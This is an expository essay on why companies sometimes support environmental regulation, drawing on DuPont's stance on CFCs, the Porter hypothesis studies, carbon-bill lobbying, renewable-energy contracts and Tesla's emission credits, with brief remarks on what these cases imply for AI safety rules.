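Thomas Lyon, writing in the magazine *Regulation* (2003), treats DuPont's conduct as a subtle form of raising rivals' costs. Regulators have more reason to believe that a rule is affordable when a company volunteers to give up its own product than when a lobbyist tells them so. If DuPont could manage without CFCs, other producers presumably could too. Lyon warns that a government might misuse such evidence, for example by imposing a standard that protects a domestic firm but does little for the environment. He thinks the benefits of ending CFCs probably outweighed any loss of competition.

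Lyon credits DuPont with a substantial lead in substitutes, but the company was not far ahead of its largest competitors. In 1989 DuPont expected to begin commercial production of HFC-134a, the main replacement in refrigeration, only months before Britain's ICI. Small producers, especially in developing countries, were the main losers because they could not afford the research or the factories.

Grey's paper, published at Cambridge, models the idea. Two identical firms make the same product by a polluting process. Each decides whether to pay for a clean process, and then both offer the government political contributions that depend on how heavily it taxes pollution. The government cares about public welfare but also gives contributions some weight. In the simplest version, customers buy the same total amount whatever the price.

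If only one firm has gone clean, a tax raises its rival's costs and pushes up the market price. The clean firm pays no tax, so it sells more and earns more on each sale. Suppose that making everything by the old process would do 300 of harm, and that the government gives contributions a quarter of the weight it gives to public welfare. Grey's formulas then produce these figures:

| | Both firms polluting | One clean, government ignores lobbying | One clean, government open to lobbying |
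|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on making the whole output by the old process | Any | 300 | 400 |
| Clean firm's market share | – | 80% | 90% |
| Clean firm's profit, before the cost of going clean | – | 160 | 202.5 |
| Clean firm's political contribution | – | 0 | 28.9 |
| Profit of each polluting firm, before contributions | 62.5 | 10 | 2.5 |

A tax of 300 earns the clean firm an extra 97.5 and costs its rival 52.5. The clean firm therefore has more to spend on lobbying, and it gets the tax raised to 400. Suppose the clean process costs 105. Without lobbying, neither firm would buy it, because the extra profit is only 97.5. With lobbying, the extra profit is 111.1 after the lobbying contribution, so one firm buys it. Harm from pollution falls from 300 to 30, and society is better off by 85 after paying for the clean process.

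Grey proves that in this model, if demand hardly responds to price, the public gains whenever lobbying leads a firm to switch to clean technology. If customers can easily do without the product, a tax shrinks the market and the clean firm gains less. The assumption about demand fits refrigerator makers fairly well, since they needed a coolant and could absorb its price, but it doesn't fit the electronics companies.

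In the model, the firm also invests first, confident that it will get the tax it wants. DuPont, however, supported a worldwide limit in 1986, before most of its spending on substitutes. The model's order appears to fit because Grey dates DuPont's reversal to March 1988.

Grey admits that the model is often wrong, since polluting industries usually oppose regulation together. He suggests that trade associations may discourage members from departing from the shared position, that a later government may repeal the rule, and that the firms with the most to gain may be too small to lobby effectively. DuPont was large and had already split from its trade association in 1980 over a law on cleaning up hazardous waste. A treaty is also harder to undo than a national tax. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) lists 197 parties to the Montreal Protocol and finds that none has withdrawn.

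### Which came first, the substitutes or the rule?

The Montreal Protocol seems to have spurred work on substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, though people often say the treaty succeeded because substitutes were ready. In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, Dugoua (2023) counted US patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 promising substitutes. There were few before 1987, and the trend was flat. She compared the later increase with that for other industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone, and estimated that the Protocol raised the number of patents by about 400% and articles by about 500%. A different comparison method gave smaller increases, of about 135% and 180%.

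Patents climbed gradually over several years after the treaty was signed. They should have jumped immediately if companies had been keeping finished inventions secret until the treaty made them valuable. Annual counts can't fully separate the treaty's effect from that of the scientific findings six months later. However, those findings also made stricter rules likely, and public alarm probably wasn't the main cause, because Dugoua finds that patents rose about as much for substitutes that consumers never encountered as for those they did.

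Chemists had known about some of the alternatives to ozone-depleting chemicals since the 1930s, and factories already made one of them, HCFC-22, in large quantities. Companies still had to test for toxicity, find cheap ways to manufacture the others and redesign equipment. DuPont said in 1986 that neither the market nor regulation had given companies enough reason to do this work, and that with the right incentives they could supply alternatives in volume in about five years. DuPont committed over $30 million to the search for alternatives in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989.

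DuPont's early research into replacements gave it enough confidence to accept a modest limit on ozone-depleting chemicals, and the expectation of that limit made further research worth paying for. Governments could then demand stricter limits because the replacements had become more certain.

### The substitutes' own damage

DuPont's preferred replacements also harmed the environment. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) still destroy some ozone. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine and do not deplete the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Scientists warned in 1988 that HCFC-22 might soon prove unacceptable, yet producers rushed to make more of it.

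When environmental groups demanded an early end to HCFCs, DuPont and the French company Elf Atochem lobbied for more time and largely got it. In 1995 governments set a phase-out date of 2020 for industrialised countries, with ten more years for servicing existing equipment. This is probably the best test of DuPont's motives, because the evidence of harm now threatened products it had just invested in. DuPont again asked regulators to wait, though it argued with some justification that a hasty ban would keep customers on CFCs, which were worse.

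Refrigerators could also be cooled with hydrocarbons, which do not harm the ozone layer. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer to build such refrigerators, and by 1996 the technology had 90% of the German household market. US safety rules kept it out of American homes, and US manufacturers, already committed to HFC-134a, had no reason to change. DuPont had an interest in ending CFCs, but also in replacing them with chemicals that only a few large companies could make.

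In October 2016, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, amended the Montreal Protocol to cut back HFCs as well. *DuPont and Honeywell*, a student essay published by Harvard that year, reports that Honeywell and Chemours, a company spun off from DuPont, pushed for the change. By then, Honeywell and DuPont had developed a new class of refrigerants with very little warming effect, after a 2006 European directive required such refrigerants in new cars. The essay is weak evidence of the companies' motives, but their position closely resembles the one in Grey's model.

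The Montreal Protocol was still beneficial overall, even though industry replaced some ozone-depleting chemicals with HFCs. The environmental institute IGSD says in *The Global Search and Commercialization of Alternatives and Substitutes* that the Protocol has halted 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals. Those chemicals are also powerful greenhouse gases, so halting their production helped protect the climate.

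### How unusual the case was

The phase-out suited DuPont because CFCs earned it little, it had the skills to make their replacements, and the Montreal Protocol also bound its competitors. Fewer than half a dozen large companies stood to gain, while the costs were spread thinly over many users. In 1997, Maxwell and Briscoe doubted that climate policy would have such favourable conditions, because the costs of cutting greenhouse gases would fall heavily on particular industries.

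DuPont's history alone cannot show which of these conditions were necessary. The early 1980s offer a partial comparison. DuPont already earned little from CFCs and knew of possible substitutes, yet it dropped the research when the threat of regulation receded, so low profits and a promising alternative were evidently not enough. But the ozone hole appeared before DuPont changed its mind, so the change can't be attributed to the renewed threat of regulation alone. DuPont is also famous because it did something unusual, and few historians would study a company that had a cleaner product and kept quiet. To learn how often firms in DuPont's position support a rule, researchers need statistics on many firms, including those that stayed silent.

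## Studies of many firms: who profits from environmental rules and who lobbies for them

In 1991 Michael Porter, who taught business strategy at Harvard, argued that strict environmental rules often make companies more competitive. Economists call this the Porter hypothesis. Porter developed it with Claas van der Linde, relying mainly on case studies. If the hypothesis is right, DuPont's hope of profiting from a rule against its own product was not unusual.

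Porter and van der Linde reasoned that pollution is often wasted material or energy, so a company that has to comply with an environmental rule will look for the waste. It may find a better product or process that recovers some of the cost of complying, or occasionally more than the full cost. They claimed this only for rules that set a goal and leave the method to industry, encourage continuous improvement, and give companies a clear idea of what to expect.

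*The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes three versions of the hypothesis. The weak version holds that environmental rules lead companies to innovate, whether or not the innovation pays. The strong version holds that the gains from innovating exceed the cost of complying. The narrow version holds that flexible rules, such as pollution taxes, produce more innovation than rules that prescribe a technology.

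Suppose a rule costs a factory $10 million a year and prompts changes that save it $4 million a year. The weak version is true of this factory, but its owner is $6 million a year worse off and has good reason to oppose the rule. The owner gains only if the changes save more than $10 million a year.

### Profits left unclaimed

Many economists found the strong version hard to believe, because a profit-seeking company would cut waste without a law if doing so saved more than it cost. Porter replied that companies don't always make the best choices, and economists have since worked out several reasons why they might not.

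Some of the reasons concern managers. A new process costs money now and saves it later, so a manager may keep putting it off until a rule forces the decision. Managers who know more about a technology than the firm's owners do may also exaggerate its cost and keep some of the difference for themselves. A rule can make this harder.

Markets can also fail to reward a profitable change. When competitors can copy part of what a firm learns from its research, every firm does too little research, and a rule requiring them all to adopt a cleaner technology can leave them all better off. Reliable green labels help the makers of clean products if buyers previously couldn't tell which products were clean.

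But a company can also profit from a rule without innovating. Limits on pollution may reduce an industry's output and raise its prices, and free pollution permits for existing producers make it harder for new competitors to enter. Customers pay for that gain, so a company's profit from a rule is poor evidence that the rule serves the public.

Companies do sometimes overlook profitable ways to cut pollution. In a Canadian programme called Enviroclub, consultants helped small and medium-sized companies prevent pollution, and all of the first 187 projects were profitable. However, the organisers required every company to carry out a profitable project, so this result doesn't show how common such opportunities are. Ambec and colleagues also cite the economist David Popp's argument that returns to research are very uneven, so a few companies can save more than a rule costs them even if the average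 company loses money. This may explain why Porter's case studies looked so favourable.

### What rules do to innovation and to profit

Studies have largely supported the weak version. An early US study by Jaffe and Palmer found that when spending on pollution control rose by 1%, research spending rose by 0.15%, with no clear change in the total number of patents. Researchers who counted only environmental patents usually found an increase, as Dugoua later did for ozone-safe chemicals. In *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues combined the results of 58 papers and concluded that environmental rules generally increase green innovation.

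Evidence on the narrow version, that flexible rules work better, is more mixed than economists would have expected. Ambec and colleagues report several studies that support it. But *Environmental Policy and Environmental R&D in the Private Sector* (Herzer, 2025) cites research in which companies in countries with stricter technical standards took out more green patents. In the same research, taxes and tradable permits either made no difference or were associated with fewer green patents.

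The strong version of Porter's hypothesis has much less support. Gollop and Roberts estimated that limits on sulphur dioxide slowed productivity growth at US power companies in the 1970s by 43%. Lanoie and colleagues later tested Porter's whole chain of reasoning with a survey of more than 4,000 companies in seven industrialised countries. Companies that reported stricter rules innovated more, which improved their business performance, but the direct cost of the rules was larger than this gain.

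Timing may explain some of the poor results, because innovation takes years and most researchers compared rules and productivity in the same year. Lanoie and two co-authors allowed for a delay in a study of 17 manufacturing industries in Quebec. They found that stricter rules reduced productivity in the first year, but that it recovered slightly in the second, and that by the fourth the gains had more than made up for the loss.

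*The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) is the main meta-analysis of the strong version of Porter's hypothesis, pooling over 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. The most common result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more common in studies of states, regions or countries than in studies of plants, firms or industries. This may be consistent, as Cohen and Tubb argue, with Porter's claim about national competitiveness, but a country can gain while many of its companies lose.

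Most researchers have found that carbon taxes and permits have no significant effect on profits, jobs or trade, partly because carbon prices have been low and governments have exempted industries or given them free permits. *Carbon pricing and competitiveness*, a review from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, points out that these findings don't prove that strict rules are harmless. Studies of rules that cost companies almost nothing can't reveal much about the effects of more expensive ones.

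### Winners and losers behind the average

An average near zero can also hide large gains and losses. *Environmental regulation and productivity growth in the euro area*, by Benatti, Groiss and colleagues, covers nearly three million firms in six countries from 2003 to 2019. They measured policy strictness with an OECD index that runs from 0 to 6. Few small firms report their emissions, so the researchers used machine learning to estimate them from company accounts.

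Benatti and colleagues found that a large tightening of environmental policy cut productivity growth at high-polluting firms by about a third on average over five years. They rejected the strong version of the Porter hypothesis, that regulation raises productivity, for firms in general. But the very largest high polluters were gaining by the third year. Firms with more equity or more past patents also coped better, probably because they could pay for new equipment and knew how to develop it. Technical standards reduced high polluters' productivity the most, taxes and permits reduced it less, and research subsidies raised it after a temporary dip. The researchers acknowledge that some gains may take longer than five years to appear.

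The newest large study, *Environmental policies and firm productivity* (Deixelberger, 2026), found similar results. In data on EU firms from 2013 to 2022, the average effects on productivity were small and often insignificant. Industries that used a lot of materials and energy or were heavily exposed to the rules tended to lose productivity, while more flexible and less exposed industries tended to gain.

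A company's attitude to a rule depends more on profit than on productivity. *The Effect of Carbon Pricing on Firm Performance* (Duan, Li and Zhang, 2024) examines the profits of 16,222 listed companies in 52 countries from 2002 to 2019. By the end of 2019, 32 of the countries had a carbon tax or tradable permits in at least part of their territory. The study compares profits before and after a carbon price began, in places with and without one, and between companies with high and low emissions for their size. Comparing companies in the same place is important because a government might introduce a carbon price when its economy is doing well, which would make the policy look better than it is.

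After a carbon price began, the return on assets of high-emission companies fell by 0.55 percentage points relative to low-emission ones, or about 13% of the average return. For a company with $1 billion of assets, that is $5.5 million a year. The average return across all companies rose slightly, so the low emitters must have gained. Investment also moved from high emitters to low emitters, but total investment did not clearly change. The effect on profits was larger where the carbon price was higher. It was weak in Europe, probably because governments there gave away too many permits in the early years.

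This is better evidence that private and public interests overlap than most tests of the Porter hypothesis provide. The companies that gained already polluted less than their competitors, so they did not have to find hidden savings. However, the sample leaves out unlisted companies, which Duan and colleagues think may suffer more because they have less money.

Some of the gains from regulation also come from companies closing. *Can Environmental Regulation Enhance Productivity?* (Lu and Pless, 2025) studied a Chinese environmental rule from the late 1990s. The rule raised the productivity of regulated firms in less polluting industries by 5% on average, partly because firms upgraded their technology and partly because some closed and production shifted to others. Some companies can therefore be right to fear a rule that makes their industry more productive.

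### Who lobbies for a rule

If a rule moves business from some firms to others, the likely winners have a reason to lobby for it. In 2004 Colorado voters approved a renewable energy requirement that the state's largest electricity provider, Xcel Energy, had opposed. Xcel then found that the requirement was a much heavier burden on its biggest competitors, which ran older gas-fired plants. It gained market share, and in 2007 it joined a successful campaign for a stricter requirement.

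Kennard, in *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020), uses this example to introduce a model of how big the advantage has to be. As in Grey's model, two rival firms offer political contributions to influence how strict a rule is. They then decide how much to produce. The rule raises the cost of every unit, but by less for a firm with more "green capital", Kennard's term for anything that makes compliance cheaper, such as modern equipment or a supply of clean electricity.

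Let *c* be the amount the rule adds to a firm's own cost per unit, *k* the amount it adds to its rival's, and *a* a measure of demand. The firm's profit before contributions is

(*a* − 2*c* + *k*)² / 9.

The firm's own extra cost affects its profit twice as much as its rival's extra cost does, so the rule raises its profit only if *k* is more than twice *c*. In the invented example below, *a* is 30 and the rule always adds 1 to the cleaner firm's cost.

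| Rule's effect on the rival's cost per unit | Cleaner firm's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | 100 |
| Adds 1.5 | 96.7 | 87.1 |
| Adds 2 | 100 | 81 |
| Adds 3 | 106.8 | 69.4 |

A firm with only a modest advantage loses from the rule and lobbies against it, even though its rival loses more. The two firms' combined profit falls in every case and customers pay higher prices, so any benefit to society must come from less pollution.

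Foreign competitors make support for a national rule less likely, because the rule doesn't raise their costs. If two foreign firms also sold in this market, the cleaner firm would gain only if the rule raised its domestic rival's costs by more than four times as much as its own.

Kennard also proves that a government that subsidises compliance with a rule may end up with a weaker rule, even though complying has become cheaper on average. If a subsidy helps the rival modernise, so that the rule adds 1.5 to its cost instead of 3, the cleaner firm now loses from the rule and turns against it.

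She tested her argument on a 2009 bill to create a national market in carbon permits, which passed the US House of Representatives but failed in the Senate. The aluminium producer Alcoa supported the bill and its competitor Noranda opposed it. Alcoa had long-term hydroelectric contracts for nearly 70% of its smelting, while Noranda's only smelter bought its power from a company that generated almost all its electricity from coal.

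Kennard began with all 8,216 listed US companies, including those that did not lobby. She counted a company as a supporter if it disclosed lobbying activity and publicly endorsed the bill. She used two measures to estimate how much the bill would cost a company's competitors, the share of them in areas that relied heavily on coal power and the share in areas with coal reserves. Missing data reduced the samples to 531 companies for the first measure and 2,722 for the second.

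Companies were more likely to support the bill if more of their competitors were in coal areas. An increase of one standard deviation in either measure raised the probability of support by around 70%. But only about 0.8% of companies were supporters, so such an increase raises the probability to only roughly 1.4%. If the 0.8% rate held among the 2,722 companies, only about 22 of them supported the bill. Most companies with dirtier competitors did nothing, which suggests that DuPont's behaviour was unusual.

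A company's own location made no significant difference. Kennard takes this to mean that relative costs matter more than absolute ones. The result fits her model less well than she suggests, since a firm's own costs should matter more than its rival's. Location may be a poor guide to what a particular company would have paid.

She calls her estimates "purely correlational". Companies choose their positions and, to some extent, their equipment and power supply. Managers who care about the climate might both buy clean power and support climate laws, in which case the clean power would not explain the support. The measure based on competitors' locations is less open to this problem, because a company doesn't decide where its competitors operate.

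### Sincere and strategic support

Kennard's method puts all public supporters of the 2009 bill in one group, but they wanted different things. Political scientists call a company's support sincere if the policy suits its business and is close to what it would choose. They call it strategic if the company would prefer no such policy but expects something worse if it withholds support. The large US electricity companies gave both kinds of support.

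| Company | Main power sources | What the bill meant for it | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exelon | Over 90% nuclear | Net gain equal to 36% of operating income | Sincere support |
| PG&E | Much nuclear and hydropower, no coal | Net gain of 8% | Sincere support |
| Duke Energy | Nearly 70% coal | Free permits would cover most of the cost | Strategic support |
| American Electric Power | 84% coal | Free permits would cover most of the cost | Strategic support |
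| Southern Company | Coal-heavy | Highest compliance costs of any electricity company | Opposition |

In the 1990s, large US polluters were almost united against climate policy. Duke and American Electric Power belonged to the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group that helped keep the United States out of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. By 2007, many chief executives thought some kind of federal limit was coming. Several states were setting up their own carbon markets, and the Supreme Court had ruled that the Clean Air Act covered greenhouse gases, so the EPA could act if Congress did not. A market with free permits looked better to them than direct EPA regulation. Environmental groups also pressed executives to act, and once a few companies had joined the campaign for a bill, others did not want to be left out.

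This kind of pressure changes a company's stated position but not what it would gain, so its support may end when the pressure does. American Electric Power opposed President Obama's next major climate policy, the Clean Power Plan, which aimed to cut emissions from power generation by 32% between 2005 and 2030. The company then still generated about 70% of its power from coal.

Other electricity companies had reduced their use of coal. Dominion Resources, for example, cut coal from 47.5% of its generation in 2006 to 15% in 2017, as gas and renewable energy became cheaper and regulators tightened the rules on other pollutants. In 2016 Dominion and nine other electricity companies defended the Clean Power Plan in court. When the Trump administration replaced it with a more lenient rule, nine companies challenged the replacement in court.

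Strategic support can also become sincere once a company has spent money on complying. In 2011 the main carmakers in the US market accepted a fuel-economy target of 54.5 miles per gallon by 2025, although most still depended on petrol engines and had no electric model on sale. GM and Chrysler could not refuse because the government had recently bailed them out. By 2019 Honda, BMW and Volkswagen had invested heavily in efficient cars. After the Trump administration moved to relax the target, they and Ford made a deal with California to keep it. Similarly, insurers and employers that had invested in complying with President Obama's 2010 health care reform later defended it in the Supreme Court.

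Rules can also lead companies to demand the same rules elsewhere. After Germany began to require catalytic converters in the 1980s, German carmakers lobbied for a Europe-wide standard that would bind their competitors too.

Silence is harder to interpret, because a company that would gain from a rule may say nothing under a hostile government, when lobbying would be expensive and probably useless. In Kennard's model, too, the cleaner firm stops contributing as the policymaker's own interest in regulation approaches zero, while the dirtier firm keeps paying to prevent change.

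### How to tell what a company wants

A company's assets are a useful first indication of whether its support for a policy is sincere. Exelon's nuclear plants made its support for a carbon price easy to believe, while American Electric Power's coal plants made its support doubtful. But researchers risk circular reasoning if they infer a company's interests from its assets and then call its position sincere because it matches those interests. Assets can also be a misleading guide to which side a company will take. Hyundai and Nissan sold some of the most efficient cars in the United States, yet they sided with the Trump administration against California, probably because they feared tariffs on their imports.

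The details a company asks for are often more informative than its general position. Duke and American Electric Power wanted free permits and objected to plans for the government to auction them. If a company supports a rule only with exemptions that remove most of its own cost, it probably wants a weak rule.

It also helps to compare a company's public positions with its trade association memberships. Exelon and PG&E left the US Chamber of Commerce in protest at its opposition to climate regulation. Several oil companies that publicly backed the 2009 bill stayed in trade associations that were working against it. In Kennard's data, a company that praised the bill in public and tried to weaken it in private would still count as a supporter. Researchers see only the lobbying that companies disclose or that somebody leaks.

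GM's position on fuel-economy rules followed the president's much more closely than it followed any change in its cars. GM accepted the target of 54.5 miles per gallon under Obama, supported Trump's plan to relax it, and went back to supporting stricter rules within weeks of Trump's election defeat.

These checks can reveal a company that wants a weak rule, but they are less useful for identifying one that wants to hurt its competitors, because such a company may sincerely ask for a strict rule. In the United States, the Clean Air Act set much looser sulphur limits for existing coal plants than for new ones. The owners of existing plants had a real interest in keeping that system, which protected them from new competitors and did little to make their own plants cleaner.

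Kennard's model suggests a way to tell whether a company mainly wants less pollution or mainly wants its competitors' customers, although she did not test it. The first kind of company should welcome anything that helps its competitors comply cheaply, such as subsidies, shared technology, or more time for small firms in exchange for fixed deadlines. The second kind should oppose such help and prefer requirements that are expensive for others, whether or not they prevent much harm.

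These questions are easier to study for pollution than for AI. Researchers can measure a power company's emissions, estimate what a carbon price would cost it, and check whether a rule is strictest where the pollution is worst. Nobody has an equivalent measure of how much danger an AI company's models create. If an AI company finds a proposed safety rule cheap to follow, its models may be safer than its competitors', or the rule may only require what the company already does.

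## Clean energy: how policy and falling costs changed what was profitable

In the studies by Kennard and by Duan and colleagues, whether a firm gained or lost from a rule depended mostly on the equipment it already had. Governments that want cleaner energy have often gone further and tried to change which equipment is worth buying. They have done this for decades with wind power, solar power and electric cars. Some have since reversed their policies, so we can see how companies respond to both the policies and their reversal.

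### Guaranteed prices

A wind or solar farm costs a great deal to build and very little to run. Its owner spends most of the money before selling any electricity and then depends on the market price for decades, and investors want a higher return for taking that risk. If a project costs £100 million and lasts 20 years, it has to earn £8.7 million a year after running costs to give them 6%, but £11 million to give them 9%. A government that removes enough risk to bring the required return down from 9% to 6% makes the electricity about a fifth cheaper without improving the technology at all. (The risk doesn't disappear. It passes to customers or taxpayers.)

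The older method is the feed-in tariff, under which grid companies must buy clean power at a fixed price for a fixed number of years. Under Germany's law of 2000, solar producers received about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, many times the market price, for 20 years. The country's solar capacity grew from about 0.1 gigawatts (GW) in 2000 to about 38 GW in 2014. By then electricity customers were paying a surcharge of more than 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for renewable power of all kinds.

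Officials have to guess the right tariff, and a wrong guess is expensive. Spain set generous solar tariffs in 2007, and developers installed about 2.6 GW in 2008. The government then capped the programme and cut the rates, and developers installed less than a tenth as much in 2009.

Britain has used contracts for difference since 2014. Developers bid for contracts in an auction, so competition does some of the guessing, and the winners sell their electricity on the ordinary market. Carbon Brief explains that a project receives a top-up when the market price is below its guaranteed price and pays money back when the market price is above it. With a guaranteed price of £60 per megawatt-hour (MWh), the payments look like this:

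| Market price | Payment under the contract | Project's total income |
|---|---|---|
| £40 | Receives £20 | £60 |
| £60 | None | £60 |
| £90 | Pays back £30 | £60 |

Projects paid back £114.4 million between November 2021 and January 2022, when a gas shortage had pushed market prices very high.

In 2023 the government set the cap on offshore wind bids too low, at £44 per MWh in 2012 prices, although turbines and borrowing had become more expensive. Strategic Energy reports that the auction awarded no offshore wind contracts. Ministers raised the cap to £73 for the next auction, and developers returned. In January 2026 the government awarded contracts for a record 8.4 GW of offshore wind. Projects fixed to the seabed won an average of about £91 per MWh in 2024 prices, 11% more than in the previous round, according to the consultancy Westwood. Ministers raised the budget from £900 million to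 almost £1.8 billion during the auction.

Solar power and onshore wind need less help. *New UK onshore wind and solar is ‘50% cheaper’ than new gas* (Lempriere, 2026) reports that solar projects won contracts at £65 and onshore wind at £72, while the wholesale price averaged £81 in 2025. The government preferred to compare them with new gas-fired power stations, at £147. Both comparisons make renewable power look somewhat more competitive than it is. The gas figure assumes that the stations run only 30% of the time, as backup, and solar farms earn less than the average wholesale price because they all produce at once.

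A contract doesn't guarantee that a wind farm will start on time either. Neart na Gaoithe, off the Scottish coast, won its contract in 2015 but began producing power only in 2024, according to Oxford's Smith School of Enterprise and the Environment.

### Tradable credits and Tesla

Governments can also arrange for polluting companies to pay cleaner ones. In 1990 the California Air Resources Board (CARB) adopted the first rule requiring carmakers to sell zero-emission vehicles. CARB later revised the rule several times, according to its *California Light-Duty Motor Vehicle Emission Control Timeline* (2026), and few such vehicles reached the road for two decades. Total sales of these vehicles in the state then passed 500,000 in 2018 and 1.5 million in 2023, two years ahead of the target.

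The rule counts credits instead of cars. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *What is ZEV?*, a Tesla Model S earned 3.3 credits in 2017 and a Nissan Leaf, which had a much shorter range, earned 1.8. A carmaker that sold 100,000 cars and had to hold credits equal to 22% of its sales would need 22,000 credits. It could earn them by selling about 6,700 cars like the Model S, so it could meet the 22% target with less than 7% of its sales.

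A company that falls short can buy credits from one with a surplus. In the year to August 2017, Tesla transferred 51,776 credits to other carmakers, and Toyota bought 35,200 of them (InsideEVs, *Unpacking The Zero Emission Vehicle Mandate*). In effect, Toyota paid Tesla to make electric cars so that Toyota could keep making other kinds. This is efficient if Tesla can make electric cars more cheaply. Companies could also save credits for later. By 2016, some had saved enough to comply for years without selling any zero-emission cars, according to an environmental group's analysis reported by Fortune (2016), and such cars had stayed at 3% of California's sales since 2014.

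Tesla makes only electric cars, so it has been able to sell credits under several governments' rules. Tesla's *Revenue Recognition*, a note in its annual accounts, describes the extra cost of earning the credits as negligible, so almost all of this income is profit. In 2020, its first profitable year, Tesla earned about $1.6 billion from credits and made a net profit of about $0.7 billion, so it would have lost money without them. Credit income was $1.79 billion in 2023, $2.76 billion in 2024 and $1.99 billion in 2025.

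The price of a credit depends on the penalty it avoids. A carmaker facing a $5,000 fine will pay up to $5,000 for a credit, and nothing if there is no fine. In 2025 the US government cut its penalties for missing emissions targets to zero, according to Invezz (2025). California's newest standards also became optional that year, after the federal government moved against the state's power to set its own. Tesla had already signed contracts to sell credits in future years, and the value of the credits still to be delivered under them fell by $3.84 billion during 2025, to $841 million.

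Tesla's third-quarter credit income fell from $739 million in 2024 to $417 million in 2025 (DealStreetAsia, *Despite record sales, Tesla's profit falls short on higher costs, fading credits*) and $113 million in 2026 (苏, 2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*). Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, operating profit fell from $1.62 billion to $718 million. The lost credit income equals about a third of that fall, and the company also blamed spending on AI, other research and staff shares (Xinhua, 2026, *Tesla's Q3 net profit falls 43 pct*).

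Tesla still made an operating profit without the credits, and its margin on cars excluding credits rose from 15.4% to 18.1%. The company's profit depended on the policy in 2020 but no longer did by 2026. Supporters of temporary help hope for this outcome, but Tesla is only one company, and it is famous because it survived.

### Separating a utility's profit from its sales

Electricity companies often have a reason to oppose energy saving. Regulators usually let them charge a price per kilowatt-hour that covers fuel, the fixed cost of wires and power stations, and a profit. When customers use less electricity, the company spends less on fuel but loses the revenue that would have covered its fixed costs and profit.

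Suppose a company sells 1 billion kilowatt-hours a year at 12 cents each. Fuel costs 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, leaving $80 million to cover fixed costs of $70 million and a profit of $10 million. If better insulation cuts sales by 5%, revenue falls by $6 million but fuel costs fall by only $2 million. Profit therefore drops by $4 million, or 40%, which gives the company a financial reason to prefer that its customers don't insulate.

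Under a policy called decoupling, the regulator later adjusts the price so that the company collects its $80 million however much it sells. In this example, the price would rise to about 12.4 cents. Customers would pay $118 million in total instead of $120 million, and the company's profit would stay at $10 million, but a household that had not cut its electricity use would pay 3.5% more.

California's experience is limited evidence that decoupling reduces electricity use. The state introduced decoupling for electricity in the early 1980s, and its use per person then stayed roughly flat for decades while use elsewhere in the United States rose. But California had also brought in strict standards for buildings and appliances. The economist Arik Levinson estimated in 2014 that differences in climate, income and population trends explained around 90% of the apparent saving in homes, which leaves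 little that decoupling could have caused.

Decoupling went worse in Maine, which introduced it for its largest electricity company in 1991, just as a recession was reducing sales. By the end of 1992 customers owed the company $52 million in price adjustments. Very little of that was because of energy saving, and the state soon dropped the scheme.

Decoupling also doesn't reward a company when its customers save energy. It only prevents the company from losing money, so regulators often add a bonus for savings. If the regulator lets the company earn a return on whatever it builds, the company will still prefer building a power station to insulating houses.

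### Experience curves

Engineers noticed in the 1930s that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a steady percentage each time the total number built doubled. Many other products have followed a similar pattern, known as an experience curve. If the cost falls by 20% per doubling, it is 80% of the original after one doubling, about 33% after five and about 11% after ten. Ten doublings multiply the total built by roughly a thousand, so costs can fall quickly for a new technology, which has a small total to double, but hardly fall for an old one.

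The price of solar panels fell from about $106 per watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019, after inflation, according to Our World in Data. That is a fall of between 20% and 25% for each doubling of cumulative capacity, depending on the method used to calculate it. Micah Ziegler and Jessika Trancik found in 2021 that the price of lithium-ion battery cells had fallen by about 97% since 1991, or 20% per doubling. The research firm BloombergNEF put the average price of a complete battery pack at $108 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, down from more than $1,000 in 2010.

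An experience curve doesn't prove that producing more makes a product cheaper, because lower prices also increase sales, and research can lower costs whatever happens to sales. Trancik and two colleagues tried to separate these effects for solar panels by breaking the cost down into factors such as efficiency, materials and factory size. They attributed about 60% of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2012 to policies that expanded the market. This is a model estimate, but it fits the timing, since the market grew fastest when Germany and a few other countries were subsidizing solar.

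A manufacturer would hardly have paid for that growth by itself, because its competitors learned from the same experience. Even with public money, the companies that lowered the cost often did badly. The German firm Q-Cells, which was briefly the world's largest maker of solar cells, filed for insolvency in 2012 after Chinese competitors undercut it. German electricity customers paid much of the early cost, and buyers everywhere got the benefit. (Some proposals for AI hope for a similar fall in the cost of checking models.)

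### Whether cheap power spreads by itself

President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers argued in *Accelerating the Clean Energy Transition* (2024) that support for clean energy need not be permanent. Fossil fuels have advantages built up over a century, such as existing networks and skills, and clean technology needs policy support to overcome them. After that, the council wrote, "private market incentives can sustain the clean energy transition."

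The geographer Brett Christophers disagrees. According to a commentary in IPS Journal, his book *The Price is Wrong* argues that companies invest based on expected profit, and that the cheapest source of electricity may not be profitable. Wind and solar farms in the same region tend to produce at the same time, so as more are built, the price of electricity falls at the times when they have the most to sell.

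Suppose electricity sells for £70 per MWh all day and a solar farm can produce it for £40. The farm is very profitable, so investors build many more, until the midday price falls to £20. If solar farms sell only at midday, and the midday price lasts for a quarter of the day, the average price across the whole day is still £57.50. Solar power would then cost £17.50 per MWh less than the average price of electricity, but every solar farm without a contract would lose £20 on each MWh it sold.

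The effect is milder in real markets. The energy economist Lion Hirth estimated in 2013 that as wind grows from almost nothing to 30% of supply, the price wind farms receive falls from 110% of the average to between 50% and 80%. Solar power reaches similar levels at only 15% of supply. Lempriere cites an estimate that large wind farms cut Britain's wholesale price by a third in 2025. Customers gain from the lower price, but owners of unsubsidised wind farms earn less for their power, which weakens the incentive to build more.

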